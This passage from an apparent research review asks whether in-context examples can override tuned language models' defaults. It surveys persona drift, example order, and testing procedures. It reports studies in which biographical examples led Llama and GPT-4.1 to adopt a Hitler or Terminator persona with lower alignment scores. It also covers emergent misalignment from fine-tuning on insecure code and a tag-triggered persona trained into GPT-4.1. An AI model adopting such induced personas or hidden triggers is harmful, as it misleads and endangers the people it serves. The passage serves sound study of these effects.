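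Some of the prompt's apparent success also came from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first question without examples and 7.00 with the prompt, so the examples accounted for only a small part of its good score. Tuned models scored well across a wide range of settings, which suggests that tuning also removes many of the poor answers that a base model occasionally produces when less probable tokens are allowed.

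Zhao and colleagues also added more examples from a high-quality training set. Scores on the first question rose until the prompt had between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off, although Llama 3.1 8B could fit more than 200 in its prompt. Choosing examples worked better than adding them at random. When the researchers searched for the examples that most improved the score, three additions raised Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. The 7.81 is a generous estimate because they chose the examples by their effect on scores in the same test.

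When the base model plateaus below the tuned model, the law of Arora and colleagues suggests that the base model already gives nearly all its weight to answering like an assistant, so $w_n$ is close to 1 and more examples can't raise it much. The remaining gap would then come from how well each model answers as an assistant, which corresponds to $P^+$, and post-training would have changed more than the prior. But the plateau could also occur because the model gives too little weight to early examples, as in some explanations of the plateau under flipped labels. MT-Bench also scores mathematics and code, which post-training may have improved, so the gap may not be purely a difference in defaults.

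Training on the same examples helps to separate these explanations. When Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B v0.2 on them, its first-question scores matched those from prompting up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, the trained model's score kept rising while the prompted model's stayed flat, so the examples contained useful information that the model wasn't using when they were in its prompt. With 3 to 30 examples, prompting worked better than training for Llama 3.1 8B, and training needed at least 2,000 to catch up. On follow-up questions, training was better for both models, even though none of the training examples had a follow-up.

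The models also responded to whether the examples' answers matched their questions, not only to the layout. With six examples in the prompt, pairing every answer with the next question reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13. Min and colleagues had found that wrong labels did little harm in classification, but an assistant's answer has to address the question, and the mismatched examples showed answers that did not.

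### What tuning adds to an answer

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) tests whether a prompted base model gives the same answers as the tuned one, which a quality score doesn't measure. It compares the answers directly, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models and questions with several reasonable answers, such as whether talent is inherited.

Tuning made Llama 2's answers to the same question more alike and much longer. On controversial topics, the answers averaged 37 words from the base model, 203 from the base model with Lin and colleagues' prompt, and 412 from the tuned model. Much of the added length came from combining points that the base model had spread across several answers. The tuned model was more likely to present both sides of a question in one answer, whereas the base model would argue "yes" in one answer and "no" in another.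 What the tuned model left out was usually unhelpful.

Lake and colleagues then tried to reproduce the tuned model's answers with the base model. Their most effective prompts included three answers by the tuned model and a hint about the content of its answer to the new question. They drew five answers from the base model and measured the share of words the closest one had in common with a tuned answer. For Llama 2, this share averaged 0.33 on one set of questions and 0.31 on the other. Two tuned answers to the same question shared 0.34 of their words on the first set and 0.36 on the second.

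They conclude that tuning selects useful behaviour from the base model without extending it. The comparison is biased towards that conclusion because it sets the best of five base-model answers against an average pair of tuned ones. The hints also supplied some of the content, so the result shows that the base model can produce such an answer when told roughly what to put in it, but not that examples alone would lead it to do so. Still, the tuned answers were clearly within the base model's range, as we would expect if tuning mostly redistributes probability.

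### Whether alignment is superficial

These experiments are part of a wider debate about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people. The name comes from a 2023 paper on the LIMA model, which became a capable assistant after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving as post-training grows well beyond 1,000 examples.

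Studies of models' internals give the hypothesis some support. *Many Biases, One Circuit* reviews earlier work in which tuning strengthened or reused existing mechanisms. In one of those studies, DPO bypassed an ability learned in pretraining without removing it. But an intact ability may be hard to elicit with examples if the bypass stays active whatever the prompt contains.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the debate quantitative by defining the complexity of a task, for a given model and target score, as the length of the shortest program that gets the model to that score. The program might contain a prompt with examples, data for further training or a set of added weights. Nobody can calculate the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, and their figures are upper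 limits on the complexity.

Prompts were the best of the very short programs, but they usually brought only modest gains. Higher scores required training data or added weights. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed a program of about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best score on school mathematics and about 3 megabytes on following instructions. After full post-training, going beyond about 1 kilobyte made little difference on either task. This may be partly because the post-training data included training material for both tests.

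Three megabytes is tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining, so in that sense tuning is superficial. It is also far more than a handful of examples contains, which helps to explain why prompts stop short of the tuned models' scores. But this figure measures the information needed to raise a base model to a high score, not the information needed to override a tuned model's default. The closest measurement of the second quantity comes from Spectrum Tuning, which removed most of the tuned models' excess loss with fewer than 40,000 training texts. The researchers did this by changing the models' weights, so it is unknown how much of that loss a prompt could remove.

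## Examples that change the persona a model presents

In the persona tests of Bigelow and colleagues, the examples and the final question were all statements to accept or reject. Examples can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. One explanation is that the model infers from the examples who is speaking and then answers everything else as that speaker would. A tuned model's default persona, or character, is an AI assistant.

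### Inferring the speaker

This explanation comes mainly from research on fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code could also say they wanted to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, further training examples are evidence about what the assistant is like. Someone who puts security holes in code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes malicious answers more likely on every subject. Marks and colleagues also cite work in which training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt all shifted the same internal representations of traits such as "evil".

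Biographical answers should be especially strong evidence about the speaker. If each answer is true of one person in ten and the answers are independent, six of them together are true of only one person in a million. The answers are also strong evidence against the default persona, because an AI assistant has no birthplace or mother and would almost never claim to have one. A single famous person explains all the answers, so the model need not treat them as separate facts, and that person's identity also implies answers to questions that the prompt never asked.

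Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested directly whether a model can infer the speaker from example replies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, but not on samples of their answers. They then presented one chatbot's answers as the model's own earlier replies and asked the model for its name. After a series of replies in German, GPT-4o became more likely to give the name of the chatbot that always answers in German. It struggled to name the chatbot that gives wrong yes-or-no answers and the one that uses words beginning with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, so a model can recognise a pattern in its answers without identifying which chatbot the pattern belongs to.

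### Biographical answers that displace the assistant

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tried to use harmless examples to displace the assistant persona of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a fully tuned model. The examples were questions and answers about details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits. No single answer identified him, and none was about ethics or politics.

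For each number of examples, the researchers asked the model five questions about identity, such as its name and its mother's name, and five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times, in separate conversations. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and gave the other answers an alignment score from 0 to 100.

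Llama identified as Hitler in about half of its answers after six examples and in nearly all of them after 15. The log-odds formula fitted this curve well. As Llama adopted the new identity more often, its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53, according to Berczi and colleagues. They also report scores of only 20 to 30 with 32 examples, so the smaller fall may come from shorter prompts. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell only from about 91 to 74. Many of those questions, particularly those about AI and society, get similar answers whichever persona the model presents.

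Other models that had finished tuning showed the same S-shaped curve but needed different numbers of examples. Qwen3-Next 80B changed more slowly than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90% Hitler answers, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

GPT-4.1 isn't harder to change in general, however. With examples based on the killer robot from the 1984 film *The Terminator*, it gave evil answers about 44% of the time after one example and 70 to 79% after more. Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the combination of model and persona. Berczi and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results can't show how much any stage of post-training contributed to the resistance.

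### Where the persona did not appear

Examples about US presidents also had some effect. With 32 of them in the prompt, 40 to 60% of answers related to the presidents. Three other sets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. All three came from earlier work in which fine-tuning on such material had changed models' behaviour more broadly. For instance, a model trained on archaic bird names had answered as if it were living in the 19th century.

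Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples can only bring out a persona that the model already knows well from pretraining. A list of birds points to a particular kind of speaker much less clearly than a biography does. The choice of model may also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the bird names had a broad effect in GPT-4.1, a much weaker effect in an open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. If examples fail in one model, the reason could therefore be that the model is insensitive to bird names in general.

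Judging the written answers may also miss small changes in probability. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) measures probabilities and reports that yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions can slightly shift a model's answers about safety, though only with questions selected because they best distinguished the personas.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, provide better evidence that familiarity matters. They ran the biographical test on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and five generic characters such as a Victorian spiritualist. A judge model checked whether answers about identity fitted the persona and rated answers to open-ended questions from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character).

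| Method | Answers that adopted the identity | Average in-character rating |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0% | 5 |
| 6 examples | 10% | 5 |
| 10 examples | 25% | 13 |
| 20 examples | 47% | 28 |
| 32 examples | 50% | 30 |
| System prompt describing the persona | 100% | 59 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers, plus the system prompt | 98% | 87 |

After 32 examples, the model adopted the target identity 50% of the time on average, but the rate was 80 to 100% for the more famous figures and zero for the more obscure ones. Hitler's crossing point of six examples is therefore a poor guide to how many another persona would need. Examples also brought less of the character into the model's other answers than a written description did.

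The shop owner's examples are therefore unlikely to change the model's persona completely. Almost any busy person could have written six short replies, so they reveal far less about the speaker than six facts about a famous person's life. They might still suggest someone brusque, and the model's replies could then become curt as well as short.

### Using examples against a fine-tuned persona

The experiments so far used examples to move a model away from the assistant persona. Berczi and colleagues also tried the reverse, using examples of ordinary assistant answers to counter a persona they had trained into the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the biographical answers for five epochs, or passes through the data, and saved a copy of the model after each one. They then filled the prompt with ordinary assistant answers, such as one saying that the model doesn't wear glasses because,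 as an AI, it has no physical form.

| Copy of GPT-4.1 | Identified as Hitler without examples | Share of the lost alignment score that examples recovered |
|---|---|---|
| After two epochs | 71% | 68% |
| After five epochs | 99% | 14% |

This was supervised fine-tuning of an already tuned model, and it used no comparisons between answers. The result therefore shows that examples can partly reverse a trained default, but not that they can reverse one created by preference tuning. The examples also had an advantage because they steered the model back toward the assistant persona that OpenAI's post-training had already established. A user who wants to move a model away from that persona doesn't have this advantage.

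Berczi and colleagues conclude that longer training concentrates the prior until examples can no longer shift it. The figures could largely be explained without such a change in how the model responds to examples. In log-odds, an identity rate of 71% is 0.9 and one of 99% is 4.6. If the example assistant answers lower both by 2.5, the first rate falls to 17% and the second only to 89%. The same evidence then removes about three quarters of the answers identifying as Hitler in the first case and a tenth in the second. This is close to the observed pattern, although the recovery figures measure alignment scores instead of identity. A stronger prior alone could explain most of the difference, and more examples might then have restored the model trained for five epochs too.

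Other fine-tuning studies also find that the amount of training matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping early mostly prevents the misalignment. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that how often a persona appears in the trained domain predicts how often it appears elsewhere, and that this relationship is much the same in Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Longer training mostly strengthens the persona in both places at once.

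Further training seems to reverse such changes more completely than examples do. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on about 200 harmless samples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. The comparison is indirect because Berczi and colleagues used a different persona and different training data.

In the copies trained for one and two epochs, the first four to eight examples of assistant answers made Hitler answers more common, and only longer prompts reduced them. Berczi and colleagues think that the question-and-answer layout resembled the fine-tuning data closely enough to trigger the persona before the content of the examples could outweigh it.

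Markers in the text can also affect which persona a model presents. The researchers trained another copy of GPT-4.1 to present the Hitler persona only when a question carried a tag. With the tag, it identified as Hitler 60% of the time. Example assistant answers that also carried the tag reduced this to 0%, but the same kind of answers without the tag raised it to 72%. The model had learned separate defaults for tagged and untagged questions, and the untagged examples appear to have strengthened the contrast between them.

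Examples alone can create the same division. When half of the examples in a prompt were tagged answers in Hitler's persona and the rest were untagged assistant answers, the model identified as Hitler nearly every time a question had the tag and stayed closer to the assistant when it didn't. Swapping the tags reversed this pattern. Examples may therefore need to resemble the situation in which a default appears in order to override it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) applies a related idea to training, proposing that how widely a learned behaviour spreads depends on how the persona evoked by the training context relates to the default one.

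### Role-play or a changed default

A reader who tried to repeat the first experiment objected that the model seemed to be knowingly playing a character, and suspected that it had taken the examples as an implied instruction to do so. After 15 biographical answers, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the user appeared to be assembling someone's profile, and it discussed that person's likely views on gender roles in the third person. The reader had put all the questions and answers in a single user message, which may have encouraged this by making them look like quoted material.

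Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same behaviour and that personas induced by examples are largely role-play. They maintained that the model still behaves like the persona, as it does after fine-tuning, and that the two cases may differ only in whether the model is aware of playing a character. In their early tests, only some answers showed signs of this awareness, and personas created by fine-tuning looked less like role-play.

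Even if the objection is right, the examples overrode the default, because an override is a change in the model's answers, and Llama's answers about its identity reversed. But the objection does weaken the case that the low alignment scores show a deeper change in the model. An actor playing Hitler convincingly would also score low for saying what he would do as ruler of the world, so other evidence is needed to tell role-play from a deeper change.

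In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared how far the effects of fine-tuning and prompting spread. They fine-tuned four already tuned models on insecure code, and prompted the original versions with eight examples of evil answers to general questions. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions whose internal representations were closer to those of the code data (the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75). The prompted models tended to give more harmful answers to questions further from the code data (+0.43). Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on an evil persona. But the examples in the prompt contained no insecure code, so there was little reason for their effect to depend on distance from it. Using the same material in both conditions would be a fairer test.

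In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained ten already tuned models on brief first-person reactions to everyday events. GPT-4o wrote the reactions in sets, each expressing one belief about the self, such as being incapable. The models then favoured replies expressing that belief by 14 to 24 percentage points on kinds of questions they had not been trained on. Versions trained on the "incapable" reactions also said "I don't know" more often to factual questions they could answer.

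Putting the belief in the prompt instead produced shifts of 7 to 21 points with the most effective prompt for each model. It also reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 task-model combinations. The prompts stated or described the belief, and some also included 8 to 32 of the training examples, so the results don't show what the examples would do alone.

Wu and colleagues found one difference between fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuned models still favoured the trained belief after the analysis controlled for how similar each reply was in meaning to the training text. When the belief came from a description in the prompt, the same adjustment removed the effect. The prompted models may have been choosing replies that resembled the description, while the fine-tuned models may have learned something more general.

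A model's internal activations may also help distinguish taking on a persona from role-playing one. A 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes separate features, or recurring patterns of activation, for a child speaking and for the assistant playing a child on request. Strengthening the first made a Claude model claim to be five years old. Checking which kind of feature becomes active as the prompt includes more biographical examples would test the role-play objection more directly than asking the model who it is.

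Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. They applied it to false claims that a persona would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a substance called the aether carries light, and to false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. If examples changed what the model represents as true, the probe should place the first group closer to the true statements.

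With 32 examples, the first group scored higher relative to the second but remained far closer to the false statements than to the true ones. In Llama, biographical answers taken from other people produced about three quarters of this small effect, so much of it didn't depend on the particular persona. Such answers produced none of the effect in the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The researchers conclude that examples change the model's answers while leaving its representation of truth mostly intact, but they acknowledge that the probe may measure plausibility instead of belief.

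They also challenged the models' statements by replying that many experts disagreed. After fine-tuning on a persona's answers, Llama defended the persona's false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the persona would also have accepted. It often withdrew the false claim while staying in character. This complicates the reply by Berczi and colleagues, because the fine-tuned persona here also looked like role-play. The system prompt may explain the difference, since it named the character during both training and testing. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on biographical answers alone.

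A more intensive method called character training had a larger effect. It used DPO to make the model favour in-character answers over its own ordinary ones, then supervised training on the character's descriptions of itself. Llama then defended the false beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe showed a clearer shift towards treating them as true. Because the method combines two kinds of training, the result can't be credited to DPO alone. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test whether examples of ordinary assistant answers could restore the assistant persona, which would have extended the reverse test to a persona that preference tuning had helped to create.

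## When a prompted change holds, and how to test it

Most of the experiments so far tested a model right after it read the examples, in a prompt the researchers controlled. The shop owner's prompt has to work for months, on questions nobody anticipated, in long conversations, and on a model that its developer will eventually replace. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from finished tuned models and doesn't compare training stages, so it shows how easily a prompted change can fail but not whether preference tuning causes the failures.

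### The order of the examples

Kossen and colleagues tested the effect of order by changing the labelling rule partway through the prompt. Some prompts switched from normal labels to flipped ones, some switched the other way, and some alternated. Once a prompt contained equal numbers of normal and flipped labels, a learner that weighted every example equally would make the same predictions in all three cases. The base and instruction-tuned models tested instead leaned towards the rule they had seen last. One long reply at the end of the shop owner's list could therefore do more damage than the same reply at the start.

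The order of the examples also affects accuracy when they all follow one rule. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took ten sets of examples for each task, put each set in ten different orders and tested every version on 500 questions. Across open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 when only the examples changed. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to the order than to the choice of examples. Choosing examples carefully but leaving their order to chance therefore addresses only about half of this variation.

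Some of this variation is due to chance, because an order can happen to do well on a particular 500 questions. But orders that did well on a separate set of questions also did well on the test questions, so part of the difference is real. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to find one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy, though an average order should already come close. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 128 orders should be about 5 points above the average, so if the best order scored 80%, an average one would reach 94% of that. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was also no better than a random order on another set.

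Adding examples to a prompt doesn't always make their order matter less. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed earlier findings that order matters less in classification as the number of examples grows. But when the examples contained worked reasoning for mathematics or detective stories, order mattered more as examples were added. The shop owner's short replies contain no reasoning, so they are probably more like the classification examples, but no one seems to have tested this for defaults of length or tone.

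### Wording, format and placement

The layout of a prompt can matter far more than the order of its examples. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave four small models the same two solved examples before each of 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. It presented the examples either inline with the question or as earlier chat turns, and worded the instruction in four ways. The table gives the range of accuracy across those wordings.

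| Model | No examples | Two examples, inline | Same examples as chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.1–88.3% | 36.6–78.2% | 89.3–89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.9–69.3% | 26.8–40.5% | 71.9–74.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 65.3–70.4% | 46.3–59.2% | 72.9–73.6% |
| Falcon3 3B | 86.0–87.1% | 87.6–88.0% | 87.9–88.2% |

Inline examples made three of the four models worse, while the same examples as chat turns helped all four. For Llama 3.2 3B, changing the wording moved accuracy by 42 points with inline examples and by 0.2 points with chat turns. The problem is the layout, so someone who tried only the inline version could wrongly conclude that examples confuse this model.

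This agrees with the gains from separate turns in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, but both studies measured how well models do a task, not whether they give up a default. In Liu's experiment on repeated labels, the chat format made a tuned Llama model less likely to copy its examples, which suggests that the two can differ. Chat turns might help a model use examples without making it more likely to give up its default.

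Text in the system message may have a more lasting effect than text elsewhere. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines AI agents whose persona was no longer in the system message but was still represented in the conversation. It concludes that the system message is particularly good at keeping a persona stable, and that without it the persona depends on how the conversation continues. There seems to be no comparable test of where to put examples that oppose a default. The four positions in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* are convenient ones to try. Each comes with a sentence telling the model to use the examples as a guide to answering, which should make the model less likely to treat them as background material.

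### When instructions and examples disagree

Most real prompts contain written instructions as well as examples, and the two may conflict. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measured how many examples a written description is worth. In their test, a model sees a few numbers scattered around a hidden mean, with a standard deviation of 60, and predicts the next one. The prompt may also describe the mean, for instance as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10.

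A description with standard deviation $\tau$ carries as much information as $c = 60^2/\tau^2$ examples, which is 36 in this case. If $m$ is the mean in the description and $\bar{y}$ is the average of $n$ examples, the best prediction is

$$\frac{c\,m + n\,\bar{y}}{c+n}$$

With four examples that average 560, the best prediction is 515, close to the description. If the description had a standard deviation of 60 instead, it would carry as much weight as one example, and the best prediction would be 550.

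The more precise description helped an ideal predictor as much as 34.6 examples would. The five models that Nguyen and colleagues tested without written reasoning each gained less than a third of that. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal predictor.

The researchers then added a warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the mean could be anywhere from 100 to 999. Examples can now count as evidence against the description. If it puts the mean near 510, a single example of 800 lowers the probability that it is right from 90% to less than 0.1%. These descriptions were worth 5.0 examples to an ideal predictor, but only 0.3 to one that didn't use the examples to judge whether the description was right. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the ideal predictor when they reasoned first. Without reasoning,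 they gained only about 1 example's worth because they made little allowance for contradictions between the description and the examples.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding examples to an instruction that may be wrong. Their results don't transfer directly to the shop, because ordinary instructions rarely come with a stated probability of being wrong, and an instruction to give full, helpful answers is a request, not a guess about a hidden number. But if the system message asks for full answers and the examples show short ones, turning reasoning on or off could well change whether the model follows the instruction or the examples.

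An instruction that conflicts with a default may also fail when the prompt contains no examples. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes small models that gave the standard correct answer when the instruction asked for something else. The obvious precaution is to make the instruction and the examples agree, for instance by asking for replies of under ten words and then showing six replies of that length.

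### Whether reasoning models gain from examples

Studies of reasoning models disagree about whether examples help. Chung and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, could lose accuracy on mathematics when given more worked examples, while the reasoning models QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved. With reasoning on, Qwen3 14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and the model wrote 24% less reasoning. It scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples and reasoning off.

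*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that eight worked examples seldom helped strong models, and concludes that examples mainly align the output format. *Absurd World* (2026) found that examples lowered accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved every problem without them, but only 88 to 98% with them, depending on the puzzle's rules. The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement. The Qwen3 comparison between 16 and 128 examples doesn't show that either number was better than none.

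All these studies test whether examples elicit an ability, but the shop owner needs examples to show the model which kind of reply is wanted. If examples mainly align the format of an answer, they suit that purpose.

A model can also fail to follow its own reasoning when it answers. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that many reasoning models did slightly worse than their versions without reasoning in conversations with several turns. The researchers read a few reasoning texts from open models and found that the models had usually recalled the constraints set earlier in the conversation but did not apply them. A tester should therefore score the reply and ignore any statement in the reasoning that the reply will be short.

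### Over a long conversation

The examples at the start of a prompt get further from the latest question with every turn, so their effect may fade. Research on this problem has mostly used personas described in a system message, so it shows how a prompted change fades but not whether a change made with examples would last longer.

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues assigned eight fictional characters to seven tuned models and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and made ordinary requests in others, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. They then cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut.

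The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user made ordinary requests. The models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards the scores the same models got without a persona. By the last round, a program that looks for wording typical of one group of texts found 41% fewer differences between the answers with and without a persona. Larger models kept their characters better, though even the largest lost some of the effect. All the conversations fitted within the models' length limits, so the character description stayed in the prompt throughout.

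Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description. The model's own replies may also contribute. Replies that resemble the default stay in the conversation as recent examples of it, and models tend to give recent examples extra weight. The experiment didn't separate these two causes.

Prompted changes fade at widely different rates in different models. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, ran three tuned models through 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each, with a system message asking for a sarcastic style, a cold style or neither. A judge model scored the replies on seven-point scales. The table gives the average distance between a styled reply and the same model's default reply to the same message.

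| Model | Sarcastic, early → late | Cold, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

Gemini stayed sarcastic almost throughout, while the other two models' distance from their default replies shrank by more than half. The distances measured late in the conversations may overstate how much sarcasm remained, because two default replies to the same message would also differ a little. Sarcasm faded more than twice as much in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment. Reani and colleagues attribute the fading to defaults that developers set through alignment, but they didn't test untuned models, so dilution could explain some of it.

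The software around a model can also remove examples entirely. Reani and colleagues used a sliding window, which limits how much of a long conversation the model receives. In such a system, examples given as early chat turns could disappear unless the software puts them back. Fading can happen well before 100 turns. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

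A long conversation can also shift the default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations over conversations of up to 15 turns, without a system message. The models drifted furthest from their usual assistant persona when discussing therapy or philosophy, and stayed close to it when coding or writing. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in much longer coding sessions and did find drift. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. These models were continuing another model's transcript, which may have worked as a long series of examples of that model's style. Condensing the conversation did not reliably restore the usual persona, but an anchor the researchers added moved every model back towards its normal assistant style.

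### When the model changes

A model update can change the default, the weight the model gives each example and the chat format at once. There seems to be little direct research on whether a prompt that overrides a default in one version still does so in the next, but existing models differ enough to warrant caution. In *ContextEcho*, neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning was enough to predict how far it would drift. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was almost twice as sensitive to the order of examples as the 3-billion-parameter one.

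Changing the settings can have a similar effect, even if the model version stays the same. Opus 4.6 used a possibly mistaken description about five times as much with reasoning on as with it off. Anyone who relies on a prompt should therefore record the model version, reasoning setting and chat format along with the text, and test again when any of them changes.

### A test procedure

A good test measures how close a prompt is to failing as well as how often it fails. For the shop owner, it could go like this:

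1. Decide what counts as success, such as a reply of under ten words that answers the question. Count unreadable replies as failures.
2. Measure the default by running the test questions with the written instruction but no examples.
3. Add 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples, trying several sets and several orders at each number.
4. Plot the share of short replies against the number of examples, with a separate line for each set.
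5. Choose a number well past the crossing point, and fix the exact examples, order and layout.
6. Try questions unlike the examples, such as an angry complaint, a message in another language or a request for a list. Ask some of them after 10, 30 and 100 turns of ordinary conversation.
7. Run a final check on fresh questions, and repeat it whenever the model, settings or layout change.

Li and colleagues found little benefit in using more than about 250 questions to choose an order. The final check needs different questions, because the winning order did well on the first set partly by luck. The method of Luz de Araujo and colleagues reduces the work in the sixth step, since the tester can prepare one long conversation, cut it at several points and reuse it for every question.

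Behaviour needs to be measured across the whole range of example counts, because it can stay the same as many examples are added and then change abruptly. The effect can also weaken again as more are added. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) links longer prompts to answers from Llama 3.3 70B that did not follow the required format, so using as many examples as fit in the prompt isn't always the safest choice.

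The further the examples push the model past even odds, the more their effect can weaken before the model returns to even odds. Suppose the log-odds of a short reply start at −3.41, as in the worked case of preference tuning, and the examples add 5.6. The total is 2.2, so 90% of replies are short. If a long conversation or an unfamiliar question weakens the effect of the examples by 39%, the model is back at even odds. With twice as much evidence from the examples, 99.96% of replies are short, and the effect would have to weaken by 70% to bring the model back to even odds.

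Removing examples measures this margin better than counting short replies to the final prompt, because nearly all the replies will be short whether the log-odds are 6 or 8. If evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, removing three quarters of them halves the evidence. A prompt with 32 examples that still works with eight would therefore have at least twice the evidence it needs.

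### How many trials are enough

A run without failures doesn't prove that failures are rare. If a prompt fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So 300 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 200 questions a day, a 1% rate would mean about two failures a day.

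| Failures in 300 trials | Observed rate | Highest rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

With no failures, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

The trials must also be independent, and repeating a few questions many times does not achieve that. Suppose one question in 30 is about a refund, and the model always answers those at length. A tester who picks ten questions at random and runs each 30 times has 300 trials but a 71% chance of including no refund question. With 300 different questions, that chance falls below one in 10,000.

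A small difference between model versions can also be due to chance. If the old version had no failures in 300 trials and the new one has three in another 300, the update may not have done any harm. Even if the true failure rate hasn't changed, three failures will all fall in the new version's run one time in eight. Using the same questions for both versions makes the comparison fairer, and only running more questions can settle a difference this small.

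### Combining examples with fine-tuning

If the curve levels off below the success rate the shop needs, adding examples won't help, and the next option is to change the weights. Bornschein and colleagues compared three ways of using the same data with Gemma 2 models: putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on them, and doing both. In the combined method, each training text contains several examples followed by a new question, and the model receives examples again when it is in use. The combined method trains on the task itself, whereas symbol tuning, which also uses prompts with examples, trains on many other tasks.

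The table gives average accuracy on 23 difficult reasoning tasks with their normal labels. The prompt-only figures use whichever number of examples worked best.

| Model size | Examples available | Prompt only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 30 | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| 9 billion | 30 | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| 27 billion | 30 | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
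| 2 billion | About 150 | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| 9 billion | About 150 | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| 27 billion | About 150 | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

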